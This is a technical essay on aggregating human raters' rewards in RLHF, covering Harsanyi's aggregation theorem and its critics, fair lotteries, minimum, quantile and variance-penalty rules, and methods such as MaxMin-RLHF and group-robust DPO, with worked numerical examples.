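John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone who meets the first premise ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain how to construct it. A rater's favourite output gets a utility of 1 and the least liked gets 0. If the rater is indifferent between receiving output *b* for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the favourite and a 30% chance of the least liked, then *b* has a utility of 0.7. Choosing other endpoints would change only the zero and the unit of the scale.

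Let $U_i$ be rater *i*'s expected utility and *V* society's. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the result, the premises imply that there are numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and *c* such that, for every lottery *p*,

$$V(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, U_i(p) + c$$

The proof is short for two raters if outputs can affect each of them separately. Write outputs as pairs of utilities, and set society's utility for (0, 0) to zero. Compare two lotteries:

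- an even chance of $(u_1, u_2)$ or (0, 0);
- an even chance of $(u_1, 0)$ or $(0, u_2)$.

Rater 1 expects $u_1/2$ from both lotteries, and rater 2 expects $u_2/2$ from both. Each is indifferent, so by the third premise society is too. By the second premise, society's expected utilities are equal, which gives $V(u_1, u_2) = V(u_1, 0) + V(0, u_2)$. Society's utility is therefore a sum of one term for each rater.

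Next, let $u_1$ lie between 0 and 1. Both raters are again indifferent between $(u_1, 0)$ for certain and a lottery that yields $(1, 0)$ with probability $u_1$ and $(0, 0)$ otherwise, so $V(u_1, 0) = u_1 V(1, 0)$. The same step for rater 2 gives $V(u_1, u_2) = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2$, where $a_1 = V(1, 0)$ and $a_2 = V(0, 1)$. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's own proof relied on an unstated assumption that people's outcomes can be freely recombined, and that later proofs don't need it.

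The three premises don't require the weights to be positive. A society could satisfy all three and still rank every lottery in the opposite order to a unanimous group of raters. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, rule this out by replacing Pareto indifference with strong Pareto.

The weights may also not be unique. Suppose a third rater's utility always equals the sum of the other two, so $u_3 = u_1 + u_2$. Then $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ equals $3u_1 + 3u_2 - u_3$, so the weights (1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, −1) give the same ranking. This will be common in RLHF if a reward model computes many raters' rewards as weighted sums of a few shared features. The ranking of policies then doesn't determine how much each rater counts. d'Aspremont and Mongin cite a condition that makes the weights unique: for each rater, there must be two lotteries between which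 only that rater has a preference.

Equal weights require anonymity, which makes the utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie, so $a_1 = a_2$. Applying this axiom means asking what society would prefer if the raters exchanged utility functions, but Harsanyi's original theorem covers only one fixed set of preferences. d'Aspremont and Mongin therefore restate the theorem in Sen's framework, which allows the utility functions to vary. Equal weights also assume that the raters' units of utility are comparable.

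*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* derives Pareto indifference from a premise that is harder to reject. The post assumes that if everyone prefers one lottery to another, the AI does too, and that at least one such unanimous preference exists. Suppose everyone is indifferent between *a* and *b* but prefers *c* to *d*. Mix *a* with a small chance of *c*, and *b* with the same chance of *d*. Everyone prefers the first mixture to the second, so the AI must too. As the chance shrinks to zero, continuity rules out the AI preferring *b* to *a*. The same argument with *a* and *b* swapped rules out the opposite preference, so the AI is indifferent between them.

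According to the post, adding a separate term for equality to an AI's utility function could lead the AI to make a choice that everyone opposes. But the weighted sum isn't the only option, because a developer can reject one of the premises.

The theorem is limited because it requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* objects that we often face uncertainty without knowing the probabilities. This objection applies less to a policy's own sampling probabilities, which the developer can compute, than to the effects of its outputs. If all raters prefer an answer because they share a false belief about a medicine, their unanimity is a poor reason to prefer it. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves mentions a similar argument that people's tastes deserve deference in a way that their factual beliefs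 do not.

### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Harsanyi's utilities describe choices between lotteries, whereas utilitarians want to add up welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. The premises do not guarantee that these utilities are proportional to welfare.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a utility equal to the square root of welfare. One outcome gives each of two people 5 units of welfare, and the second gives one of them 10 and the other none. Total welfare is 10 in both cases, but total utility is about 4.47 for the equal outcome and 3.16 for the unequal one, so a society that maximises total utility will choose the equal outcome. This rule is prioritarian, meaning that it treats a benefit as mattering more the worse off its recipient is.

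John Weymark developed a related objection, that even the linear form of the result depends on a convention. If we replace each utility $u_i$ with $v_i = e^{u_i}$, which ranks everything in the same order, then ranking outputs by $\sum_i u_i$ is the same as ranking them by $\sum_i \log v_i$. A utilitarian rule for the old utilities is therefore Nash welfare for the new ones. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) summarises the objection as a mismatch between von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, which is ordinal (it concerns only rankings), and utilitarianism, which needs cardinal utilities, whose differences have a meaning.

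Fleurbaey and Mongin reply with another theorem. They imagine a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. Each person's welfare matches their own ranking of outcomes but need not be proportional to their utility. They then assume the utilitarian can extend this ranking to lotteries while obeying Harsanyi's premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of utilities represents the extended ranking, so both this sum and total welfare represent the same ranking of riskless outcomes.

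If person 1's welfare rises by one unit and person 2's falls by one unit, total welfare stays the same, so the weighted sum of utilities must too. Person 1's gain in weighted utility therefore equals person 2's loss, whatever levels they started from. This requires weighted utility to rise with welfare at the same constant rate for both people. Utility is then a linear measure of welfare, and anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. The proof also requires people's welfare to vary independently. Fleurbaey and Mongin concede that the weights may be unequal.

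A critic can still deny that a utilitarian should accept Harsanyi's premises for lotteries, but then society may choose a gamble that everyone would rather avoid. Suppose again that everyone's utility is the square root of welfare. Everyone then prefers 5 units of welfare for certain to an even chance of 11 or nothing, because √5 ≈ 2.24 exceeds ½√11 ≈ 1.66. A society that maximises expected total welfare would still choose the gamble, because its expected welfare is 5.5 units per person.

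Greaves defends Harsanyi differently and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity. She concludes that Harsanyi had no independent scale to confuse with utility and was entitled to make utilitarianism precise in his own way.

Neither defence is enough to justify averaging the rewards used in RLHF, because Bradley-Terry rewards aren't von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities either. Raters choose between definite outputs, not lotteries. A reward gap reflects how consistently a rater chooses the better output, so a more careful rater with the same attitude to risk might show a larger gap. Harsanyi's theorem supports averaging such rewards only if each rater's rewards are a linear function of that rater's utilities. *The Sign Estimator* infers utilities from choices between outputs, so it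 must assume this to rely on Harsanyi's theorem. A developer could test the assumption by asking raters to choose between a definite output and a stated chance of a better one.

### Combining before or after averaging

Suppose, then, that raters do judge policies by their expected rewards. Harsanyi's theorem implies that any rule other than a weighted sum must violate the second or the third premise. Which one it violates depends on whether the developer combines the raters' rewards before or after averaging over outputs:

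$$\text{output level: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[W(r(y))\big] \qquad\qquad \text{policy level: } W\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)]\big)$$

For the mean, the output-level and policy-level values are equal because they add up the same terms in a different order. For the minimum and the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product), the output-level value never exceeds the policy-level value. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which applies to all concave functions.

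Suppose two raters give output *x* the rewards (1, 0), *y* the rewards (0, 1) and *z* the rewards (0.4, 0.4). The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Expected rewards | Mean | Minimum, output level | Minimum, policy level | Product, output level | Product, policy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always *x* | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always *y* | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
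| *x* or *y*, even chance | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | **0.5** | 0 | **0.25** |
| Always *z* | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.4 | **0.16** | 0.16 |

The output-level minimum selects *z*, even though both raters expect 0.5 from the even mix and only 0.4 from *z*. The rule therefore breaks weak Pareto over policies. It would still select *z* if both raters gave *z* a reward of 0.01.

The policy-level minimum selects the mix and respects the raters' unanimous preference, but it violates the independence axiom. It ranks always *z*, with a minimum of 0.4, above always *x*, with a minimum of 0. Mixing each policy evenly with *y* reverses this ranking, even though both receive the same chance of *y*. The mixture of *z* and *y* has expected rewards of (0.2, 0.7) and a minimum of 0.2, while the mixture of *x* and *y* has a minimum of 0.5.

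The product also selects *z* at the output level and the mix at the policy level. At the output level, the product and the sum of logarithms rank single outputs identically but can rank mixes differently. For example, an even chance of (1, 1) or (6, 6) has a higher average product than (4, 4) for certain (18.5 versus 16), but a lower average sum of logarithms (1.79 versus 2.77).

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, defend the output-level approach with nearly the same example. Their equal outcome gives each of two users slightly less than 0.5. They object that a policy that picks at random between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is unfair every time it runs and fair only on average. The argument is persuasive when the equal outcome lowers expected reward only slightly, as in their example, but here *z* lowers each rater's expected reward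 by a fifth.

The choice also depends on how people encounter the outputs. A high average over possible answers doesn't help someone who asks a single medical question and gets a bad answer. But someone who uses a chatbot every day for minor tasks will experience something close to the average.

The output-level approach is easier to implement because it gives each output a fixed reward that ordinary RLHF can maximise. At the policy level, the value of an output depends on what else the policy produces. For example, producing *x* more often raises the policy-level minimum if the policy mostly produces *y*, but lowers it if the policy already produces *x* more than half the time.

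### Diamond's fair lotteries

The policy-level minimum ranks the mix of *x* and *y* above both *x* and *y*, although the mix only ever produces one or the other. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that society can reasonably have such a preference. Suppose two people have equal claims to one indivisible good. Giving it to the first person corresponds to *x*, giving it to the second corresponds to *y*, and tossing a coin corresponds to the mix. If society is indifferent between *x* and *y*, Harsanyi's second premise implies that it is also indifferent between the coin toss and either of them. Diamond thought the toss better because it gives both people a fair chance.

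*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows more generally that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances conflict with the independence axiom. A developer who values fair chances for their own sake must reject Harsanyi's second premise and therefore his argument for the mean.

Because *x* and *y* have the same mean reward, RLHF training with the KL penalty keeps them in the proportions of the reference policy, so the mean doesn't equalise people's chances. If the reference policy produced *x* nine times as often as *y*, the trained policy will too.

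Defenders of Harsanyi point out that Diamond's preference can lead to inconsistency over time. Suppose the coin favours the first person. Society must now choose between giving that person the good and tossing again. If a toss is always fairer than a direct gift, society should keep tossing forever. Diamond's supporters can answer that the second person has already had a fair chance, so the situation after the toss differs from the one before it.

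Another defence is to include fairness in the utilities. If people mind being denied a chance, losing a fair coin toss is a better outcome for them than being passed over, and Harsanyi's premises can accommodate the difference. This doesn't work with ordinary RLHF data. Raters see finished outputs but not the probabilities with which the policy produces them, so their rewards can't reflect whether those probabilities were fair.

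A comment under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* adapts Diamond's case to a powerful AI. One agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants 90% of it turned into staples. Without the AI they would fight, each with a 30% chance of success. If the AI must leave neither agent worse off in expectation, it has to prefer a 50/50 lottery between the two results to either result for certain, which violates expected utility theory. Another participant suggests tossing a coin first and then building an AI that maximises the winner's utility. The first commenter replies that such an AI would not embody the agents' joint preferences, because the agents would have chosen the lottery themselves.

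### Within each prompt or across prompts

So far the policy has answered only one prompt. With many prompts, a developer who uses the policy-level minimum must also decide whether to find the worst-off rater separately for each prompt or once, after averaging each rater's rewards over all prompts. This choice does not affect the mean.

Suppose two prompts are equally common. The policy can answer the first with *x* or *z*, and the second with *y* or *z*. If the developer maximizes the lowest rater's reward on each prompt separately, the policy answers *z* both times, and each rater's expected reward is 0.4. If the developer instead averages each rater's reward over the two prompts and maximizes the lower average, the policy answers the first prompt with *x* and the second with *y*, and each rater's expected reward is 0.5. Both raters prefer the second policy, so the within-prompt minimum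 violates weak Pareto, as the output-level minimum did.

The across-prompt minimum assumes that good answers to one prompt can compensate a rater for bad answers to another. This is plausible for minor matters of style, but much less plausible for the pupil in the earlier example who needed to hear about the Pell Grant, since better answers about homework won't pay for college. If a "rater" stands for a whole group, the members who benefit may not be the ones who received the bad answers.

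Fan and colleagues describe a similar choice for an AI assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members like different desserts. To be fair over time, the assistant's choice must depend on who got their favourite dessert in previous weeks. A chatbot that treats each conversation separately can't keep track of this, so it can balance raters' rewards only on average. Keeping track also makes training harder. Fan and colleagues prove that it is computationally intractable to find a policy that even approximately maximises the expected Nash welfare of rewards accumulated over many steps, but they note that an efficient method exists for maximising the Nash welfare of expected rewards.

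Taking the minimum across prompts also makes the best answer to one prompt depend on how common the other prompts are. Suppose the first prompt rises from half of all requests to three quarters. If the policy kept answering it with *x* every time, rater 2's expected reward would be only 0.25. The best policy now answers the first prompt with *x* a third of the time and with *z* otherwise, and still answers the second with *y*, which gives each rater an expected reward of 0.45. The best policy's answers to the first prompt have changed even though every rater's reward for each output is the same as before. Under the mean, the best answer to the first prompt is *x* at both frequencies.

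## The minimum, quantiles and penalties for disagreement

A developer who doesn't want one rater's gain to offset another's loss as easily as it does under the mean can give low rewards more weight. The minimum is the most extreme option, since it scores an output by its lowest reward alone. Quantiles and penalties for disagreement satisfy different axioms, although they look like milder versions of the same idea. A large enough penalty can select an output over one that every rater prefers.

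### What the minimum guarantees

- Weak Pareto holds. If every rater prefers *a* to *b*, the rater who gives *a* its lowest reward gives *b* an even lower one, so *b* has the lower minimum.
- Strong Pareto fails. The vectors (0, 5) and (0, 10) tie, although rater 2 prefers the second and rater 1 is indifferent.
- Anonymity and IIA hold, as they do for the mean.
- Reinforcement holds. When two groups merge, the lowest reward for *a* comes from one of them, and that group's minimum for *b* is lower still.
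- Pigou-Dalton holds in its weak form and fails in its strict form. A transfer leaves both raters above the receiver's old reward, so it can't lower the minimum. But it doesn't raise the minimum if somebody else is worse off: (0, 2, 8) ties with (0, 4, 6).
- Pairwise majority consistency fails. In the earlier example, the minimum ranks B (4, 4, 4) above A (9, 9, 1), which two of the three raters prefer.
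- Independence of unconcerned raters fails, as the vectors (5, 2, 8) and (5, 4, 4) showed.

The minimum's failures of strong Pareto and independence have the same practical consequence. If one rater gives every answer a 0 and nobody gives a lower reward, all the answers tie and the other raters' preferences have no effect.

The minimum also tends to fall as more people judge an output. If raters' rewards for an output differ only by normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of 10 rewards averages about 1.5 below the true value, and the lowest of 100 averages about 2.5 below it. A developer who compares minima should therefore use the same raters for every output.

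### Leximin

Leximin breaks ties between minima by comparing the next-lowest rewards, so it ranks (0, 10) above (0, 5). Equivalently, it compares two vectors by the lowest reward that occurs a different number of times in each, and ranks the vector with fewer occurrences higher. This second definition makes leximin's properties easy to prove.

Independence of unconcerned raters follows because a rater who gives both outputs the same reward *x* adds one *x* to each vector, which changes no difference between the counts. We can therefore leave indifferent raters out when proving strong Pareto. If all the remaining raters prefer *a* to *b*, the lowest reward among them occurs only in *b*'s vector, so *a* ranks higher. Strict Pigou-Dalton holds for a similar reason. A transfer changes only two raters' rewards, and the lowest of their old and new rewards is the receiver's old reward, which occurs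 only before the transfer.

Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that leximin ranks (1, 1, …, 1) above (0, 100, …, 100), no matter how many raters would gain 99 units from the second vector. The minimum has the same drawback.

Endriss describes a way to approximate leximin with a single number, which is the sum of the rewards after they are sorted from lowest to highest and multiplied by the weights 1, α, α², .... As α approaches 0, the ranking approaches leximin, but any fixed α ranks some pairs differently. With two raters, (1, 1) scores 1 + α and (0, 100) scores 100α, so α must be below 1/99 to match leximin. If rater 2's reward of 100 were larger, α would have to be smaller.

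A simpler repair adds a small multiple of the mean to the minimum. This restores strong Pareto, because any gain that harms nobody raises the mean, but it doesn't restore independence of unconcerned raters. The new rule ranks (5, 4, 4) above (5, 2, 8), whose minimum is lower. If the reward of the first rater, who is indifferent, falls from 5 to 1 in both vectors, the minima tie and the higher mean puts (1, 2, 8) first. Leximin would still rank (1, 4, 4) higher.

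### Taking the minimum over groups

Raters seldom submit enough comparisons to fit a separate reward model to each one, so experiments with the minimum usually apply it to groups of raters. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that later work uses as its main baseline. It doesn't require a record of which group each rater belongs to. The developer starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that makes that rater's choices most probable, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Training then applies the minimum at the policy level, alternating between finding the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updating the policy to raise that group's reward.

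In a small experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. Four fifths of the simulated preference data favoured positive reviews and one fifth favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 acting as the raters. The training data came from 60 simulated users in two groups with different preferences, and the clustering step placed every user in the right group after four rounds. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. The researchers repeated the experiment with three pairs of groups. In the last row, the first group outnumbers the second by ten to one.

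| Training | Pair 1: first, second group | Pair 2: first, second group | Pair 3: first, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

When the groups are unequal, the single reward clearly represents the minority poorly. For the first pair, the pooled reward model agreed with only 42% of the minority's choices, worse than chance. But the users in the clustering step were evenly divided, so the second row is the fairer comparison for MaxMin-RLHF, and there the second group gains about 8, 2 and 3 percentage points. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

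Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result, a lower bound on how much less reward a group gets from single-reward RLHF than from the best policy for that group alone. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. This is a good reason to expect pooled training to neglect small groups. It doesn't show that using the minimum across groups removes the gap, because one policy can't give two groups their highest reward if their best policies differ.

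### Groups, people and what the minimum compares

Taking the minimum over groups satisfies anonymity for groups but not for individual raters. Suppose raters 1, 2 and 3 form one group, rater 4 forms another, and a group's reward is the mean of its members' rewards. Raters 1, 2 and 3 give an output rewards of 6, 6 and 0, and rater 4 gives it 4. Both groups have a mean of 4, so the output scores 4. If raters 3 and 4 exchange rewards, the group means become 5.33 and 0, and the output scores 0, even though the four rewards are the same.

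The number of groups determines how egalitarian the rule is. One group containing everyone gives the mean, and a separate group for each rater gives the minimum. Group sizes have no effect. For example, with groups of 900 and 100 people, the rule prefers an output with group rewards (4, 4) to one with (9, 3). This choice lowers the reward for each of the 900 people by five units and raises it for each of the 100 by one.

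The minimum protects a small group only if the developer can estimate that group's rewards. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% before the two groups fared similarly. A reward model fitted only to a small group's comparisons is inaccurate, so the policy maximises the wrong reward for that group. SharedRep-RLHF instead shares features between groups, as Zhong and colleagues do, and fits only the weights separately.

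The researchers compared the two methods on film reviews, with a minority that cared mainly about positive sentiment and a majority that cared about brevity. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, its average score was 0.59 with separate reward models and 0.69 with shared features. A policy trained on the true rewards reached 0.81. On school mathematics problems, where the minority preferred long explanations, shared features did better when the minority supplied 5% of the data (0.29 against 0.14) but worse at 15% (0.28 against 0.32) and 20% (0.27 against 0.30). Sharing features seems to help most when a group has little data. The mathematics results are erratic, though, since separate models scored higher with 1% of the data from the minority than with 5%.

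Other researchers apply the worst-case idea to the training loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, by reading an implied reward off the policy's probabilities. *Group-robust* DPO, as the survey *RLHF* (2025) presents it, minimises the highest loss of any group:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{g} w_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the DPO loss on group *g*'s comparisons, and the weights $w_g$ are non-negative and sum to one, so the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The full objective also includes a KL penalty. The survey reports that this method narrowed the gap in loss between the best-fitted and worst-fitted groups by 34% on one benchmark without lowering the average win rate.

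A group can have a high loss without being badly off, because the loss also depends on how consistently the group chooses. Suppose group 1 chooses *a* over *b* 95% of the time, and group 2 is indifferent and chooses each half the time. Group 2's loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when the policy's implied rewards for *a* and *b* are equal, and higher whenever they differ. Minimizing the highest loss therefore gives the two outputs equal implied rewards. This ignores group 1's clear preference even though group 2 has none, which violates strong Pareto between groups. A minimum over group rewards would create that tie only if group 2 were also the worse-off group.

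Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare each group with its own best outcome instead. They divide the average reward a group would receive from its best fixed lottery over outputs by the average reward it actually receives. This ratio, called distortion, is 1 if the group does as well as it would under that lottery. Their algorithm gives users different lotteries depending on which groups they belong to, and a user may belong to more than one.

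The difference from the minimum matters when one group can never receive much. Suppose output *x* gives two groups the rewards (2, 3), output *y* gives them (1.9, 10), and each group's best possible reward is the higher of its two. The minimum selects *x*. The worst-group distortion is 3.33 under *x* and 1.05 under *y*, so minimizing it selects *y*. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues report a worst-group distortion of 1.08 for their algorithm and 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a single policy that no other policy beats in comparisons across the whole population. Part of this advantage comes from serving different people different coffees, which a rule that ranks outputs on behalf of everyone cannot do.

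### Quantiles as positional dictatorships

A low quantile is similar to maximin, except that it can ignore very low rewards from a few raters. With ten raters or fewer, the 10% quantile is the minimum. With 100 raters, it is the tenth-lowest reward, and the nine lowest have no effect on it. Suppose output *a* gives nine raters −1,000 and the other 91 a reward of 5, while *b* gives everyone 4. The 10% quantile ranks *a* higher, by 5 to 4. The minimum and the mean both rank *b* higher, since the mean for *a* is about −85.

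Such rules set the score to the *k*th-lowest reward, whoever gives it. Social choice theorists, following the economists Louis Gevers (1979) and Kevin Roberts (1980), call them positional dictatorships, and Endriss calls them *k*-rank dictators. Anonymity holds because the dictator is a position in the sorted list. IIA also holds. Weak Pareto holds because if every reward rises, so does the *k*th-lowest. Strong Pareto fails because a gain at any other position may leave the score unchanged.

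Every positional dictatorship except the minimum also fails the weak form of Pigou-Dalton. In the vector (0, 5, 9), moving one unit from rater 2 to rater 1 gives (1, 4, 9), and the median falls from 5 to 4. The same happens for any *k* above 1 when *k* − 1 raters have 0, one has 5 and the rest have 9. Moving one unit from the rater with 5 to a rater with 0 lowers the *k*th-lowest reward to 4. A quantile can therefore rise when reward is taken from a worse-off rater and given to a slightly better-off one, if the latter holds the decisive position.

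The median also fails reinforcement:

| Raters | Rewards for *a* | Rewards for *b* | Medians | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 5 and 4 | *a* |
| Group 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 9 | 1 and 0 | *a* |
| Both | 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 1 and 4 | *b* |

A developer who uses medians could find that *a* wins in each of two countries and loses when their data are merged.

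Endriss notes that every positional dictatorship violates independence of unconcerned raters. For example, the median ranks (5, 2, 8) above (5, 4, 4), but if the first rater gives both options 1 instead of 5, it ranks (1, 2, 8) below (1, 4, 4). The median can also go against the majority, despite its reputation as the majority's choice. It ranks (1, 5, 9) above (2, 0, 10), although two of the three raters prefer the second.

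Quantiles are useful because they resist bad data. One careless or malicious rater can veto any output under the minimum and can shift the mean as far as the scale of rewards allows, but has little influence on the 10% quantile of a large group. However, the quantile treats low ratings from nine malicious raters the same as low ratings from nine people whom an output seriously harms. A developer should therefore set the quantile from an estimate of how many ratings are unreliable, and should not describe the result as a guarantee for the worst-off.

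### Averaging the worst-off share

A tail average is the mean of the lowest rewards, for example those of the worst-off 10% of raters. In finance, it is called conditional value at risk. In the example with 100 raters, the ten lowest rewards average −899.5 for *a* and 4 for *b*, so the tail average selects *b*. The tail average is one of Endriss's weighted sums of sorted rewards, with equal weights on the lowest *k* rewards and zero on the others.

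Tail averages satisfy weak Pareto, anonymity, IIA and the weak form of Pigou-Dalton. A transfer within the worst-off share leaves that share's total reward unchanged, and a transfer into it from outside can only raise the total, even if the giver then falls into the share. Strong Pareto fails because raising the reward of a rater outside the share has no effect on the average.

Two other axioms fail because which raters count as worst-off depends on everyone's rewards. With three raters, let the score be the mean of the two lowest rewards. The vector (5, 2, 8) then scores 3.5 and (5, 4, 4) scores 4. The first rater is indifferent between them, but if that rater's reward rises from 5 to 10 in both vectors, the scores become 5 and 4. The ranking reverses, so independence of unconcerned raters fails.

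Averaging the lowest half of a group's rewards violates reinforcement, which requires that if two separate groups both rank *a* above *b*, the combined group does too. Suppose one pair of raters gives *a* (5, 5) and *b* (4, 9), and another pair gives *a* (1, 1) and *b* (0, 9). The rule ranks *a* above *b* for each pair, by 5 to 4 and by 1 to 0. For all four raters together, the two lowest rewards average 1 for *a* and 2 for *b*, so the rule ranks *b* first.

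### When a penalty for disagreement breaks weak Pareto

Another rule scores each output by its mean reward minus λ standard deviations. The vector (2, 12) has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 5, so with λ = 2 it scores −3, while (1, 1) scores 1. The rule selects (1, 1), although both raters prefer the other output. Rater 2's large gain lowers the score because it increases the spread.

To find out which penalties avoid this, we can calculate how the score changes as one rater's reward rises:

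$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r_i}\big(\bar r - \lambda s\big) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}\right)$$

The score falls if rater *i* is more than 1/λ standard deviations above the mean. With *n* raters, there is a limit to how far above it one rater can be. If rater *i* is *d* above the mean, the other rewards are *d* below it in total, and their squared distances add up to at least $d^2/(n-1)$, which happens when they are all equal. Therefore

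$$n s^2 \ge d^2 + \frac{d^2}{n-1} = \frac{n\,d^2}{n-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{s} \le \sqrt{n-1}.$$

A higher reward never lowers the score as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

This condition is also enough for weak Pareto, because giving every rater the same extra reward raises the score by that amount, and any further gains can't lower it. Above the limit, weak Pareto fails. The limit is 1 for two raters, 0.5 for five and about 0.1 for 100, so a λ that is small enough for a few raters can be too large for many. Suppose 100 raters all give one output 0, and 99 of them give a second output 0.5 while the last gives it 100.5. With λ = 0.2, the first output scores 0 and the second scores about −0.49, even though every rater prefers the second.

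Penalising the variance is worse in this respect. The change in the score is then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r_i}\big(\bar r - \lambda s^2\big) = \frac{1}{n}\big(1 - 2\lambda (r_i - \bar r)\big),$$

which is negative once rater *i* is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. If rewards have no upper bound, every positive λ violates weak Pareto for some vectors. If they lie between 0 and *R*, a rater can be at most $R(n-1)/n$ above the mean, so the rule is safe when λ is at most $n/(2R(n-1))$, or roughly 1/(2*R*) for a large group.

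Both penalties satisfy anonymity and IIA. They also satisfy strict Pigou-Dalton, because a Pigou-Dalton transfer between raters keeps the mean and reduces the spread. Neither satisfies independence of unconcerned raters. With λ = 0.5, the standard-deviation rule scores (5, 4, 4) at 4.10 and (5, 2, 8) at 3.78, so it ranks the first vector higher. Raising the first rater's reward to 10 in both vectors changes the scores to 4.59 and 4.97, which reverses the ranking.

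Reinforcement can fail even when λ is below the limit. Again let λ = 0.5. One pair of raters gives *a* (10, 10) and *b* (9, 11), and a second pair gives *a* (0, 0) and *b* (−1, 2). The rule ranks *a* above *b* for each pair, but it ranks *b* above *a* for the combined group, by 2.79 to 2.5, because *b* brings the two pairs' averages slightly closer together.

A developer can keep the aim and avoid the Pareto problem by penalising only shortfalls. The score is then the mean minus λ times the average distance below the mean, counting zero for raters above it. If a rater above the mean gains one unit, the mean rises by 1/*n* and the average shortfall rises by less than 1/*n*, so the score rises for any λ up to 1, whatever the number of raters. With λ = 1, the vector (2, 12) scores 4.5 and (1, 1) scores 1.

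### Model error and human disagreement

Developers use the same formulas with ensembles of reward models. They train several reward models on the same comparisons, for example from different random starting points. If the models' rewards for an output differ widely, developers treat this as a sign that the data provide little guidance about that output. Subtracting a penalty for the spread, or taking the lowest reward, makes the policy less likely to exploit one model's mistakes. Hahami and colleagues analyse a minimum and a variance penalty that serve this purpose.

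More data should reduce that spread, but it doesn't make the raters agree. If half the population strongly prefers *a* and the other half strongly prefers *b*, every model trained on a large pooled dataset will give the two outputs nearly equal rewards. The ensemble then shows almost no spread even though the raters are completely divided.

The difference also affects how a developer should choose λ. For an ensemble, the developer can base λ on experiments that measure how often the models err, whereas for raters the choice depends on how much the developer thinks inequality matters. Violating weak Pareto is hard to defend in either case. If five reward models all rate one output above another, a penalty with λ above 0.5 can still reverse that ranking.

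Some methods deal with the two kinds of spread separately. Mukherjee and colleagues subtract a margin for estimation error from each group's expected reward and then take the minimum over groups. Their margin is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group counts as worst-off. Zhong and colleagues calculate a confidence set for each party and use the least favourable rewards in it. Parties with little data may then appear worse off than they are. If one party's estimated reward is 5.0 with a margin of 0.1, and another's is 5.5 with a margin of 1, the cautious estimates are 4.9 and 4.5. The second party then counts as worst-off, although its estimated reward is higher. This may be a sensible precaution for a neglected minority, but the party gets priority because data about it are scarce, not because it is known to be disadvantaged.

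### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effects of hidden context with distributional preference learning, which estimates a distribution of rewards for each output. The distribution takes one of two forms, and its spread can remain even with unlimited comparisons.

The mean-and-variance model returns a mean μ(*a*) and a standard deviation σ(*a*), which define a normal distribution. If a rater chose *a* over *b*, the training loss is

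$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The fraction compares the gap between the means with the combined spread. The categorical model divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten evenly spaced rewards and returns a probability for each. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a reward drawn for *a* exceeds one drawn for *b*, counting ties as half.

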